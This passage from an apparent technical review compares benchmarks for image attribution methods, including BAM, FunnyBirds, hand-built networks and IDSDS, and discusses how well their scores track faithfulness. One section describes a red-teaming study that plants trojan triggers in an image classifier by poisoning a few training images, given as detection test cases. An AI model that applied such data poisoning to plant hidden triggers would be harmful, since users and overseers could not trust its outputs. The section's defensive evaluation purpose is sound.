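A network may use only part of an object, and some measures penalise a faithful map for this more than others. A flower part in an8Flower has one colour, which a network could recognise from a fraction of the part. If it used a quarter of the part's pixels, a perfectly faithful map would have an overlap of 0.25. Arras and colleagues reject overlap scores for this reason and measure the share of attribution inside the mask, which doesn't require a map to fill the object. However, this measure also gives a perfect score to a map that marks a single arbitrary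 pixel of the target.

Brandt and colleagues built a network in which one can see how unequal the pixels are. Some of its units respond to a row of three pixels like this:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Contribution | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Value in a binary mask | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The brightest pixel contributes nothing, and the pixel on the right counts against the pattern. Brandt and colleagues included such rows to make their network more like a trained one.

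### Classifiers built by hand

One way to avoid the problem of not knowing what a trained network has learned is to use a classifier that isn't trained. For example, Guidotti wrote a pattern matcher to use the pattern and nothing else, so nobody has to infer what it uses.

Such a program, however, has no trained layers to examine. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note in the September 2026 framework, which Guidotti co-wrote, that rule-based classifiers can therefore test only methods that work from inputs and outputs, such as LIME, and not Grad-CAM. Brandt and colleagues add that Guidotti's image classifier is linear, and that attribution is easiest for linear models.

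Their own solution was to choose the weights of convolutional networks by hand. In each network, four convolutional layers detect small patterns, and three more layers combine them into classes using "and", "or" and "not". A unit for "A and B" adds its two inputs and subtracts 1, and the network clips the result to between 0 and 1, so the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. A unit for "A or B" does the same without the subtraction. A unit for "not A" computes 1 minus A. The networks made no errors on their test images.

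Brandt and colleagues knew every weight in the network, but they still had to decide how to divide credit for a class score among the pixels. They let an "and" unit pass its full influence to both inputs and an "or" unit divide its influence among its active inputs. They also left out images in which a class depended on the absence of an either-or pattern, because the correct map was ambiguous. These decisions are sensible, but someone else could make different ones for the same network.

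The 2023 results differ considerably from those on CLEVR-XAI. By the same measure, the share of attribution on the correct pixels, Integrated Gradients scored 0.93 and Guided Backprop 0.57. Brandt and colleagues observe that Integrated Gradients darkens the pixels, which ideally suits classes defined by the presence of a pattern. On the grey scenes of CLEVR-XAI, the method scored only 0.27 with a black baseline. Its 0.71 in the table came from an average-colour baseline, which Arras and colleagues chose because it did best against the target mask. None of the fourteen methods that Brandt and colleagues tested gave a fully correct map for a class defined by the absence of a pattern.

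Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up realism in both the images and the model to get a known answer. People use attribution maps largely to discover things that nobody intended, like the grey patch in Decoy MNIST. One drawback of a network with hand-picked weights is that it has only the quirks its builder thought of.

A hand-built network may also compute the right function in an unusual way, and this can change which method scores best. Lee and colleagues measured the effect on tables of numbers by running each test on a hand-built network and a trained one. In one test, a switch cancels the influence of another input. On the hand-built network, Integrated Gradients had a mean squared error of 0.175, against 0.055 for an estimate of SHAP's average from samples. On the trained network, the errors were 0.060 and 0.068, a difference well within the variation between runs. Lee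 and colleagues think the cancellation in the hand-built network pushes the gradients of hidden units to zero, while a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so some of the gradient remains. Someone who saw only the first result would avoid Integrated Gradients because of a weakness that mostly disappears in trained networks. The comparison isn't exact, because the trained networks were imperfect and may have caused some of the error. Lee and colleagues accept that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones.

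Lee and colleagues tested trained networks on images of shapes and dinosaurs drawn on textured backgrounds. In one version, every background appeared equally often with every shape, so the background gave no information about the class. Integrated Gradients put 95% of its attribution on the shape in a convolutional network, but only 68% in a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare patches from anywhere in the image. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer uses more of the image, but it is also possible that Integrated Gradients works less well on transformers. Scoring attributions against the shape's mask cannot distinguish between these explanations.

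## Correct answers defined by amount

Some benchmarks define how much each element should count, whereas a binary mask gives a network's main evidence and its weakest evidence the same value. The designers either decide these amounts in advance, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues call "a priori" in their February 2026 review, or measure them on the trained network through "interventions".

An a priori answer can be relative, signed or exact. A more specific answer requires its designers to assume more about what the network learned.

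### The same object in two models

Yang and Kim's benchmark BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods) pastes 10 kinds of object into 10 kinds of scene. Each object is a third to half the size of the scene and has a random position. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 images, so knowing the object doesn't help to guess the scene, or vice versa.

Yang and Kim tested both their object model and their scene model on images with the object or the scene removed. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

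| Test images | Object model | Scene model |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

This is strong evidence that the object matters far more to the object model. It doesn't show which parts of the object matter, but BAM doesn't require that information. As Yang and Kim point out, a network may have more than one set of important features, and comparing two networks avoids having to choose one set.

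BAM has three scores. All of them scale each map to values between 0 and 1 and take the average value $g$ inside the object's region. The model contrast score (MCS) averages $g$ over the correctly classified images to get $G$, and compares the object model $f_o$ with the scene model $f_s$:

$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_o) - G(f_s)$$

Higher is better. Without the subtraction, a method that gave every pixel zero would look ideal for the scene model.

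The input dependence rate (IDR) uses only the scene model. It compares an image $x_n$ that contains the object with the same scene $\tilde x_n$ without it:

$$\mathrm{IDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,g(f_s, x_n) < g(f_s, \tilde x_n)\,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The object should get less attribution than the piece of scenery it covers, because the scenery helps identify the scene and the object doesn't. When Yang and Kim removed the object, the model's confidence rose in most images (86.7% in their text, 79.5% in their table) and stayed about the same in the rest. In those remaining images, the object may matter at least as much as the scenery, so even a faithful method could score below 100%.

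For the input independence rate (IIR), Yang and Kim add a dog-like patch $\delta_n$ to an image and adjust its pixels until the network's outputs hardly change. In one example, the list of outputs had a length of 31.9 and the patch moved it by only 0.2. The score is the share of images in which the attribution of the region changes by less than 10%:

$$\mathrm{IIR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,\frac{|g(f, x_n+\delta_n) - g(f, x_n)|}{g(f, x_n)} < 0.1\,\right]$$

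The methods ranked differently on the three scores in 2019. Grad-CAM had the highest MCS of the pixel-based methods, while Gradient's was low. These two methods did best on IDR and IIR. Most other methods gave the patch much more attribution than the original region in over 80% of images. Guided Backprop highlighted the dog's edges whether or not the dog mattered to the prediction.

A high IIR alone is weak evidence, because a method that returned the same map for every image would get 100%. That method would get an MCS of 0, and its IDR would also be 0 because neither of the two compared values would be smaller. Gradient's high IDR therefore can't come from ignoring the image. Gradient seems to respond better to changes in the image than to differences between the two models.

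Yang and Kim also tried to vary the importance of the dog gradually. They trained ten scene models, adding dogs to every bamboo forest image in the first, to two classes of scene in the second, and so on up to all ten. The more classes have dogs, the less a dog helps to recognise a bamboo forest. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points in the first six models and by at most 2 points in the last four. The effect dropped sharply after the sixth model rather than declining steadily, so the data don't support a fine ordering of the ten models.

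### Evidence for and against a class

BAM used only positive attributions, so it can't test whether a method recognises evidence against a class. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) introduces a task in which nearly every image contains such evidence. Each image is 65 × 65 pixels and shows circular and square frames of random number, size and position. An image belongs to class 1 if the circles cover more pixels and to class 2 if the squares do. In one image, the squares cover 270 pixels and the circle covers 180. The correct map for class 2 is positive on the squares and negative on the circle, because the network would be more certain of class 2 if the circle were absent.

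The network was trained on 450,000 images so that it would learn the rule almost perfectly, and it classified just over 99% of the test images correctly. The table shows how well the maps from several methods correlated with the correct map on example images in 2022. Input × Gradient multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and Deep SHAP is a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks.

| Method | Correlation with the correct map |
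|---|---|
| LRP, mixed rules | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient, Deep SHAP | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The last method marked all the frames and nothing else, so it would have scored excellently against a binary mask of the frames, but it wrongly gave every frame a positive value. At each layer, it multiplies the attribution it passes down by a ratio that can't be negative, so every pixel ends up with the sign of the class score. For the rejected class, whose score was negative, it made every frame negative. The mixed version applies this rule only in the convolutional layers and passes on both positive and negative contributions in the later layers.

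Brandt and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2023 using their hand-built networks. Guided Backprop had a precision of 0.70 on pixels that counted for the class and 0.44 on pixels that counted against it. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), presented in August 2026, extends the approach to hand-built vision transformers and again reports an imbalance between the two kinds of pixel.

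The signs in the circles-and-squares task depend on the baseline, as Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, which made the frames 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the network's first layer so that its predictions stayed the same. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zeros, then gave the bodies of the frames no attribution. After the shift, however, an image of zeros represents one completely filled with frame. The correct map uses a baseline of −1, which represents a blank image, so the two maps compare the input with different images. Input × Gradient can't be defended in this way, because it has no baseline to choose and always gives a zero pixel zero attribution.

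A correlation tests the sizes of a map's values as well as their signs. Suppose the network estimates a frame's area from its outer edge. A faithful map would have large values at the edge and small ones elsewhere. Even if all its signs were right, it would correlate imperfectly with a correct map that gives every pixel of a frame equal weight. Mamalakis and colleagues accept that the network only approximates the rule, so some mismatch is inevitable even for a perfect method.

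### Weights assigned in advance

An exact answer needs a rule with numbers in it. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, draw up to two circles, two squares and two crosses in an image. In their simplest task, a network learns to output a weighted sum:

$$F = 0.55\,c_1 + 0.27\,c_2 + 0.18\,c_3$$

Here $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the numbers of each shape, scaled so that one shape counts as 0.5 and two as 1. The paper argues that a network that estimates the function correctly must have learned the weights.

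For this sum, the argument holds for whole shapes. The dataset includes images with two, one and no shapes of the first kind, so an accurate network has to lower its output by 0.275 whenever one of these shapes is removed. Assigning the weights gives the same answer as removing the shapes.

The argument fails for their classification task. The label is 1 if the number of first shapes minus half the number of second shapes is at least 0, and otherwise it is 0. These are all the possible cases:

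| | No second shape | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No first shape** | 0 → label 1 | −0.5 → label 0 | −1 → label 0 |
| **One** | 1 → label 1 | 0.5 → label 1 | 0 → label 1 |
| **Two** | 2 → label 1 | 1.5 → label 1 | 1 → label 1 |

The label is 1 whenever the first shape is present or the second is absent, so a network can be perfectly accurate without counting shapes. The assigned weights are 1 and 0.5, but any two positive weights with the first at least twice the second, such as 1 and 0.1, would produce the same nine labels. The network's accuracy is therefore no evidence that it gives the first shape exactly twice the weight of the second.

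Removing shapes also gives a different answer from the assigned weights here. An image that contains only one first shape has the label 1, and the label stays 1 when the shape is removed. Removing the shape therefore has an effect of 0 on the label, although the shape's assigned weight is 1.

A third task passes each count through a sine curve, so the first shape contributes $0.55\sin(\pi c_1/2)$. One such shape adds 0.39 to the output and a second adds only 0.16, so the single weight of 0.55 can't describe both steps. In their September 2026 framework, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object more generally that assigned weights describe global importance, while an attribution map is about one image.

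The designers also have to spread a shape's weight over its pixels. Suppose a circle of 400 pixels has a weight of 0.55 and a square of 1,600 pixels has a weight of 0.27. If each pixel gets its shape's full weight, the circle's total is 220 and the square's is 432, although the formula gives the circle about twice the weight. Dividing each weight by the shape's area makes the pixels add up to the shape's weight, but then a pixel in a small circle counts for more than a pixel in a large one.

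To check their answers, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared them with maps from a modified version of LIME. The earth mover's distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for the worst, was between 0.04 and 0.09. This version of LIME hid whole shapes, in every possible combination, so it had the shapes' boundaries from the start. The match is therefore better evidence for the weights given to the shapes than for the accuracy of LIME as people normally use it.

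In the main comparison, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Assessing fidelity in xai post-hoc techniques*, tested 16 methods on shapes drawn over textures. They concluded that gradient and backpropagation methods were more accurate than perturbation methods and class activation maps, though noisier. Their 2023 preprint of the study, *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, compared 13 methods. These are some of its averages for the dataset with the most varied textures. The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two maps' values at each pixel, after both maps are scaled to add up to 1.

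| Method | Distance (0 is best) | Overlap (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 0.019 | 0.245 |
| LRP | 0.022 | 0.202 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.030 | 0.144 |
| Gradient | 0.030 | 0.119 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.256 | 0.038 |
| RISE | 0.302 | 0.039 |
| LIME | 0.394 | 0.015 |

Although this benchmark has exact correct values, at the scores these methods reached it mainly tests where the attribution falls rather than how a method divides it between the shapes. For example, an image might contain one shape of each kind, all the same size, with weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. A map that covered the shapes exactly but gave each a third of the attribution would ignore these weights, yet its overlap would be 0.33 + 0.27 + 0.18 = 0.78, over three times the best average in the table. The emphasis on location may explain why Guided Backprop came first here, even though its attributions in BAM barely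 changed with whether the dog mattered.

### Removing a part and measuring the change

*FunnyBirds* doesn't assign any importance in advance. Its birds have a body and five removable parts. There are 4 kinds of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 9 of tail and 6 of wings, which makes 2,592 combinations, and Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth drew 50 of them at random as classes. They rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. The importance of part $j$ is the drop in the logit $f$ of the class when the part disappears:

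$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus j)$$

The renderer redraws the scene without the part, so the picture has no hole. A bird without a beak would still be unlike anything in a training set of complete birds, so the training images include birds with missing parts. If several classes match the remaining parts, the training target divides the probability equally among them. Unlike ROAR, *FunnyBirds* explains and tests the same network. Clean removal is much harder with photographs. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the design to binary images in September 2026.

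A map's attribution for a part is the sum over the part's pixels. The map "marks" a part if this sum reaches a certain percentage of the total. *FunnyBirds* has six tests of a map:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data check | How much of a set of parts sufficient to identify the class the map marks |
| Preservation check | How often the prediction stays the same when only the marked parts remain |
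| Deletion check | How often the prediction changes when the marked parts are gone |
| Distractibility | How many unimportant parts and background objects the map leaves unmarked |
| Single deletion | Whether the map ranks the parts in the same order as the measured drops |
| Target sensitivity | Whether maps for two other classes each favour the parts that the bird shares with that class |

The first four tests together give the completeness score, single deletion gives the correctness score, and target sensitivity gives the contrastivity score. The overall result is the average of these three scores. In the distractibility test, an object or part counts as unimportant if removing it lowers the logit by less than 5%. Two further scores describe the network rather than the attribution method. They are the network's accuracy and the share of background objects that are unimportant to it.

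The interventions produce exact numbers, but single deletion uses only their order. It computes the rank correlation $\rho$ between the map's totals and the measured drops, and rescales the average to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\rho$. A map gets the maximum score if it ranks the parts correctly, even if it makes a slightly more important part look a hundred times more important.

In 2023, Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small image patches, had the highest overall score, 0.90. Among methods that work with any network, Integrated Gradients did best on average. LIME was about as complete, but its maps gave little information about the relative importance of parts. Taking the absolute value of Integrated Gradients made the maps slightly more complete but less contrastive, probably because negative values help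 show which parts belong to a different class. Every method was weak on correctness, so they were better at finding the important parts than at ranking them.

The ranking also changed with the network. RISE and Input × Gradient, for example, swapped places between some of the three networks. Nishankar and colleagues likewise found that rankings from convolutional networks didn't reliably hold for vision transformers.

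### Parts that can replace each other

The formula for $g_j$ considers the removal of only one part at a time, so it can miss the importance of redundant parts. Suppose a network gives a bird class a score of 10 if the image shows that class's beak or tail, and 0 if it shows neither. Removing either part alone leaves the score at 10, so both parts get an importance of 0, even though removing them together lowers the score to 0.

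The Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP estimates, avoids this result by averaging over the orders in which one could add the parts. If the beak comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 10 and the tail adds nothing. If the tail comes first, it gets the 10. The average is 5 for each part, which adds up to the full score. But the Shapley value has a blind spot of its own, which appears when one compares three different networks:

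| The network's rule | Drop without beak | Drop without tail | Drop without both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for beak or tail | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 and 5 |
| 10 only for beak and tail together | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 and 5 |
| 5 for each part separately | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 and 5 |

Single removal gives a different result under each of the three rules, while the Shapley values are the same under all three. However, the drops from single removal add up to the full score only under the last rule. Brandt and colleagues' rules for assigning credit in their hand-built networks would split the credit under the first rule, like the Shapley value, and give both parts full credit under the second, like single removal. Each answer is correct under its own definition of importance, and the definitions agree only if the parts don't interact.

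The choice can reverse how a benchmark ranks two maps. Suppose the first network also gives 1 point for wings, regardless of the other parts, and nothing for eyes or feet. Single removal then gives the wings 1 and every other part 0, while the Shapley values are 5 for the beak, 5 for the tail, 1 for the wings and 0 for the rest. A map that matched the Shapley values would have a rank correlation of 0 with the measured drops and a single-deletion score of 0.5, the average for a random order. A map that marked only the wings would get a perfect 1 on both measures, although the wings supply only 1 of the 11 points.

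*FunnyBirds* acknowledges that this test assumes a simplified version of the network processes each part separately. It justifies the assumption by arguing that attribution maps also give one number per feature, so testing them on combinations of features has little point yet. That is reasonable as a description of what the maps can express, but the assumption favors networks that come close to treating features separately. Hesse and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for BagNet's high score.

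A bird's parts are often redundant in the *FunnyBirds* data. With 50 classes drawn at random from 2,592 combinations of parts, the chance that some other class differs from a given bird only in its tail is about 14%, and the chance that one differs only in its eyes is about 4%. So when one part is removed, the other four usually still identify the class, and the training target is the same as for the complete bird. A perfectly trained network would then give the class the same probability with or without the part.

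The logit can still fall, and *FunnyBirds* measures that fall. If the other 49 classes have logits of 0, a drop from 14 to 11 in the correct class's logit leaves its probability above 99.9%. The measured importance reflects how much a part adds to the logit, not whether the network needs the part to recognise the bird. Measuring what would change the classification could give a different ranking for the same network.

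The preservation and deletion checks partly make up for this because they can remove several parts at once. In the beak and tail example, removing both would reveal their joint importance. *FunnyBirds* could also render every combination of parts, since five parts have only 32 combinations. For the 500 test birds, this would take 16,000 images, enough to compute the single drops, the joint drops and the exact Shapley values for the same network.

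## Realism of the images and reuse on new data

*FunnyBirds* relies on a computer's ability to redraw a bird without its beak. Most people who need attribution maps have real images, such as X-rays or street scenes, and an existing network. Two of the seven properties describe how much a benchmark differs from that situation.

Evaluations differ in the type of visual element they use, which ranges from simple figures through complex ones to photographs. They also differ in reusability, meaning whether users can build the test from their own images. These properties are separate, although in the table by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues the five benchmarks with real images are also the only five reusable ones.

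Mosaics are the easiest design to reuse. *DAVE* (2026), which presents an attribution method for vision transformers, uses them with ImageNet photographs and existing networks. With drawn images, only the design can be reused, not the images themselves. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, for example, adapted the design of *FunnyBirds* to tables of numbers and time series.

### Why photographs have no known answer

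The designer of a drawing chooses every element and can make all but one of them useless for predicting the label. Nobody has that control over a photograph of a goldfish, where the orange colour, the bowl, the water and the owner's hand may all help to predict the label. A network may use any mixture of these clues. More natural pictures contain more of them, so it is harder to infer from the labels which ones the network uses.

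Adebayo and colleagues ran into this problem with their pictures of dogs and birds, whose backgrounds always matched the label. Their network was accurate on the background alone, so they treated the background as the correct attribution. But Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same pictures and found that it was also highly accurate on the animals alone, so the first network may have used the animal too.

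Many researchers use outlines drawn by people instead. *Unifying VXAI* lists 119 works that compare explanations with answers taken from a dataset, and 50 of them use synthetic data. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) scores a new method partly by the share of positive attribution inside the object's outline, using 879 ImageNet photographs for one of its networks. These outlines show only where the object is, not whether the network relies on it.

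### Photographs with new labels

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and paired species that networks easily confuse, such as two kinds of tern. They randomised the labels so that nothing already in the photographs would predict them. They then gave every photograph with the positive label the same kind of alteration, such as a blur or a watermark, and left the rest unchanged. An accurate network therefore has to detect the alteration. Each pair's test set has 200 photographs, and the chance of guessing at least 190 correctly is about 1 in 10⁴⁴.

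A network can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence, so the correct region includes every place where an alteration could appear, even in unaltered photographs. The score is the share of total absolute attribution that falls inside this region.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of species and a random alteration, and 70% of them reached an accuracy above 95%. For these networks, a faithful map should score close to 100%. SHAP did best of the five methods tested in 2021, with an average of 69%. However, the correct region covered 40% of the image on average, so a map with random values would have scored about 40%. The methods also tended to detect the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence. LIME, for example, can hide a watermark by switching off superpixels, but it can't add one to a photograph without one.

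In another test, Zhou and colleagues weakened the original clues without removing them. Each photograph kept its label with probability $r$, so a network that ignored the alteration could expect an accuracy of at most $r$. They calculated Shapley values for the network's accuracy and found that, in a perfect classifier, the altered region should get at least $1.5 - r$ of the attribution, or all of it at $r = 0.5$ and 70% at $r = 0.8$. SHAP followed the expected decline for watermarks, and Gradient did so only on photographs that contained the watermark. Neither method followed it for the other alterations, even though SHAP is supposed to estimate Shapley values.

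The correct answer is less certain for some alterations, such as dimming, than for others, such as watermarks. The centre of a photograph may be dark because someone dimmed the photograph or because the bird is dark, and the brightness of the edges helps to tell which. The edges then act as a suppressor, so a faithful map might mark them.

The larger drawback is that the test requires training a new network on meaningless labels. Zhou and colleagues recommend the test as a "dry run" before analysing the real network. The developer trains a network that must use a known feature, then checks whether the planned attribution method finds that feature.

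### Planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted trojans in a network that could already classify photographs. A trojan is a hidden rule that links a trigger to a wrong class. For one trojan, they pasted a smiley into 1 in every 3,000 training images, relabelled those images "bullfrog", and trained the network for two more passes through the data. The smiley measured 64 × 64 pixels, about 8% of the image. They varied its colours and position and blurred its edges so that the network wouldn't simply learn to detect a sharp border.

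The network then answered "bullfrog" for 95.8% of new images with the smiley patch, and three other patches worked in 92% to 98% of images. This is strong evidence that the patches drive the network's answer. Planting the study's twelve trojans lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by only 2.9 percentage points.

Casper and colleagues computed maps with 16 attribution methods for 100 images containing trigger patches, using two networks. They measured the correlation between each map and a mask of the patch. For comparison, they also scored an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network. In the 2023 results, only Occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Five other methods, including Gradient and LIME but not Integrated Gradients or LRP, did modestly better than it on average.

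These results are worse than one would expect from methods that have a strong, visible cause to find. The measure may account for part of the shortfall, because correlation, like an overlap score, penalises a faithful map that marks only part of the patch. A map of a quarter of the smiley's pixels would have a correlation of only 0.48. Two of the four patches also work on only one class of image. A green star makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan but doesn't have this effect on other objects, so the network has to recognise the wallet too, and a mask of the star leaves the wallet out. Neither problem explains why an edge detector should do as well as a method that examines the network.

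Casper and colleagues also planted triggers using objects already in the photographs, for example by relabelling photographs that contained a fork as "cicada". They consider these triggers perhaps the most realistic, but the triggers worked in only 31% to 43% of new images, so the evidence that the network uses them is weaker for these more natural images. The test of attribution methods used only the pasted patches. Casper and colleagues caution that planted rules tend to be unusually strong, so real defects may be harder to find.

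### Patches that a network ignores

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, leave a network trained on ImageNet unchanged and generate the images to suit it. They begin with an image $X$ of random noise and adjust the pixels of one patch until the network gives a high score to some class $a$, such as "goldfish". Then they generate a second patch that activates another class $b$ but has no effect on the score for $a$. This null patch is the solution to

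$$\min_{\text{null}}\ \mathcal{L}_b + \big(\Phi_a(X_{a,\text{null}})-\Phi_a(X_{a})\big)^2 + \big(\Phi_a(X_{\text{null}})-\Phi_a(X)\big)^2$$

Here $\Phi_a$ is the score for class $a$, the subscripts of $X$ list the patches in the image, and $\mathcal{L}_b$ is low when the null patch activates class $b$. The two squared terms penalise any change in the goldfish score when the null patch is added, whether or not the goldfish patch is present. A faithful map for "goldfish" should therefore assign no attribution to the null patch.

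Khakzar and colleagues generated 1,000 such images. The table shows how much attribution the null patch received in 2022; lower values are better. Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the network's prediction.

| Method | Attribution on the null patch |
|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.704 |
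| Gradient | 0.835 |
| Deep SHAP | 1.03 |

The paper defines this score as a share of all attribution, but also states that the score leaves out the background. A value of 1.03 would make more sense as a ratio to the attribution on the other patch. If so, the score doesn't penalise attribution that falls on the noise, which would help explain why Grad-CAM does well here but puts only 9% of its attribution on the target in CLEVR-XAI.

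The optimisation makes the two differences small but not necessarily zero, so Khakzar and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the null patch as guaranteed to contribute nothing. The optimisation also controls only the patch as a whole, so half of the patch could add 3 to the goldfish score while the other half subtracts 3. A faithful map would then mark the halves with opposite signs, and a method that drops the signs, as Gradient does, would give the patch a lot of attribution.

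Another of their experiments uses two patches, each sufficient for the same score, like the interchangeable beak and tail in the bird example. Extremal Perturbation usually marked only one of them, since a single patch preserves the answer. Guided Backprop came closest to treating both alike, but it also marks null patches, so it was probably highlighting everything visible. A user who saw only this experiment would have wrongly ranked Guided Backprop above Extremal Perturbation for finding irrelevant patches.

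This test uses a network trained on photographs, but the test images are artificial and show coloured patches on noise. The network was not trained on such images, so it may behave differently on them than on photographs.

### Deleting patches from ImageNet photographs

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, plant nothing and measure the correct answer on ordinary photographs. Their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) divides each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid. They blank one of the 16 patches at a time, record how far the logit of the correct class falls, and compare these drops with the total attribution in each patch:

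$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle A(x_n)_{p}\big\rangle,\ \big\langle f(x_n)-f(x_n^{p})\big\rangle\Big)$$

Here $A(x_n)_p$ is the attribution in patch $p$ of photograph $n$, $x_n^p$ is the photograph without that patch, and $r$ is the rank correlation over the 16 patches. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average.

Blanking out a patch would normally put an image out of distribution, so Hesse and colleagues train the network further on ImageNet with one random patch blanked out in half of the images. This matches the test, which compares each of the 16 altered versions with the intact image and so gives altered and intact images equal weight. The researchers choose the patch without looking at the image or its label, so the patch's position can't reveal the class. Unlike ROAR, IDSDS uses one retrained network for all attribution methods.

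The extra training barely changed the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on intact photographs (76.1% before and 76.9% after), but raised it from 41.9% to 54.0% on photographs without their most important patch. However, the score now applies to the retrained network rather than the original. Hesse and colleagues found that the probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the two versions, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and a different network, VGG-16. The two versions are clearly similar, but a difference more than a third as large as that between separate designs is not negligible.

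Retraining also changed which method came first. Without retraining, Grad-CAM scored 0.342 and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of random pixel values scored 0.261. After retraining, Integrated Gradients scored 0.255 and Grad-CAM 0.236. Part of Grad-CAM's original lead may have come from how the network reacted to the holes. Among methods that work with any network, none scored above 0.255 on ResNet-50 in 2024. BagNet reached 0.797, but single deletion probably favours it here, as it does in *FunnyBirds*.

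The ranking of methods was nearly the same for all three ways of filling the blank patch (rank correlations of at least 0.96). A finer grid of 64 patches also gave a similar ranking, but most methods then scored between 0 and 0.06. IDSDS does not measure where attribution falls within a patch, and like single deletion in *FunnyBirds*, it can miss evidence that appears in two places.

What a user has to supply differs from test to test:

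| Test | Images | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaics | the user's own, in a grid | the user's own, unchanged |
| Zhou and colleagues | the user's own, altered and relabelled | a new one |
| Casper and colleagues | the user's own, with pasted patches | the user's own, trained further |
| Khakzar and colleagues | noise with generated patches | the user's own, unchanged |
| IDSDS | the user's own, with one patch blank | the user's own, trained further |

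None of these tests combines ordinary photographs with an unchanged network and a known answer.

### Scores in 2026

*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) tests a new method of the same name on IDSDS and *FunnyBirds*. To rate a patch, DECAF compares the original image with a copy that lacks the patch. It gradually reveals both from an uninformative starting image and records the difference between their scores at each step. It counts only differences in the same direction as the final one as evidence. The results are rank correlations averaged over two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the layers.

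| Method | *FunnyBirds* | ImageNet (IDSDS) |
|---|---|---|
| DECAF, nine steps | 0.406 | 0.379 |
| RISE | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.271 | 0.242 |
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.200 | 0.295 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.197 | 0.341 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.299 | 0.447 |

KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, has the highest score on ImageNet. Lei You lists it separately because it blanks the same patches as the test, which gives it an unfair advantage. DECAF has a similar advantage, since its pairs of images also differ by the deletion used in the test. Blanking each patch once and taking the size of the change scored 0.371 on ImageNet, slightly less than DECAF with nine steps. The *FunnyBirds* result is better evidence for DECAF, because the test replaced parts differently from the method and DECAF still beat the single change by 0.083.

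Even KernelSHAP's 0.447 is far from 1, likely in part because it estimates Shapley values, which can differ from the effects of single deletions.

### Whether results carry over

The four older methods that don't use the test's deletions (RISE, DeepLIFT, and Integrated Gradients with a black or a random baseline) rank in exactly the opposite order on *FunnyBirds* and ImageNet. However, four methods are a small sample, and DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients with a random baseline score almost the same on *FunnyBirds*. Hesse and colleagues published scores on both tests for 19 methods in 2024, and the two sets of scores have a rank correlation of 0.67. The tests therefore agree, but only to a limited extent, and many of the 19 methods are close variants of one another. In those results too, Integrated Gradients did better with a black baseline on the drawn birds and with a random baseline on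 photographs.

Gevaert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022 after applying a range of measures to eight image datasets. Results on one dataset did not necessarily generalise to another, and Deep SHAP did not always beat DeepLIFT, which requires less computation. Their measures have no ground truth, so some of the variation may come from the measures rather than the attribution methods. They excluded BAM because its scores can't be calculated for any other dataset, and they recommend running a separate benchmark for each use. Zhou and colleagues' results support this advice, and they come from tests in which the correct answer was known. SHAP behaved as expected for watermarks but not for other alterations to the same kind of photograph, so a result can fail to hold even when only the clue changes.

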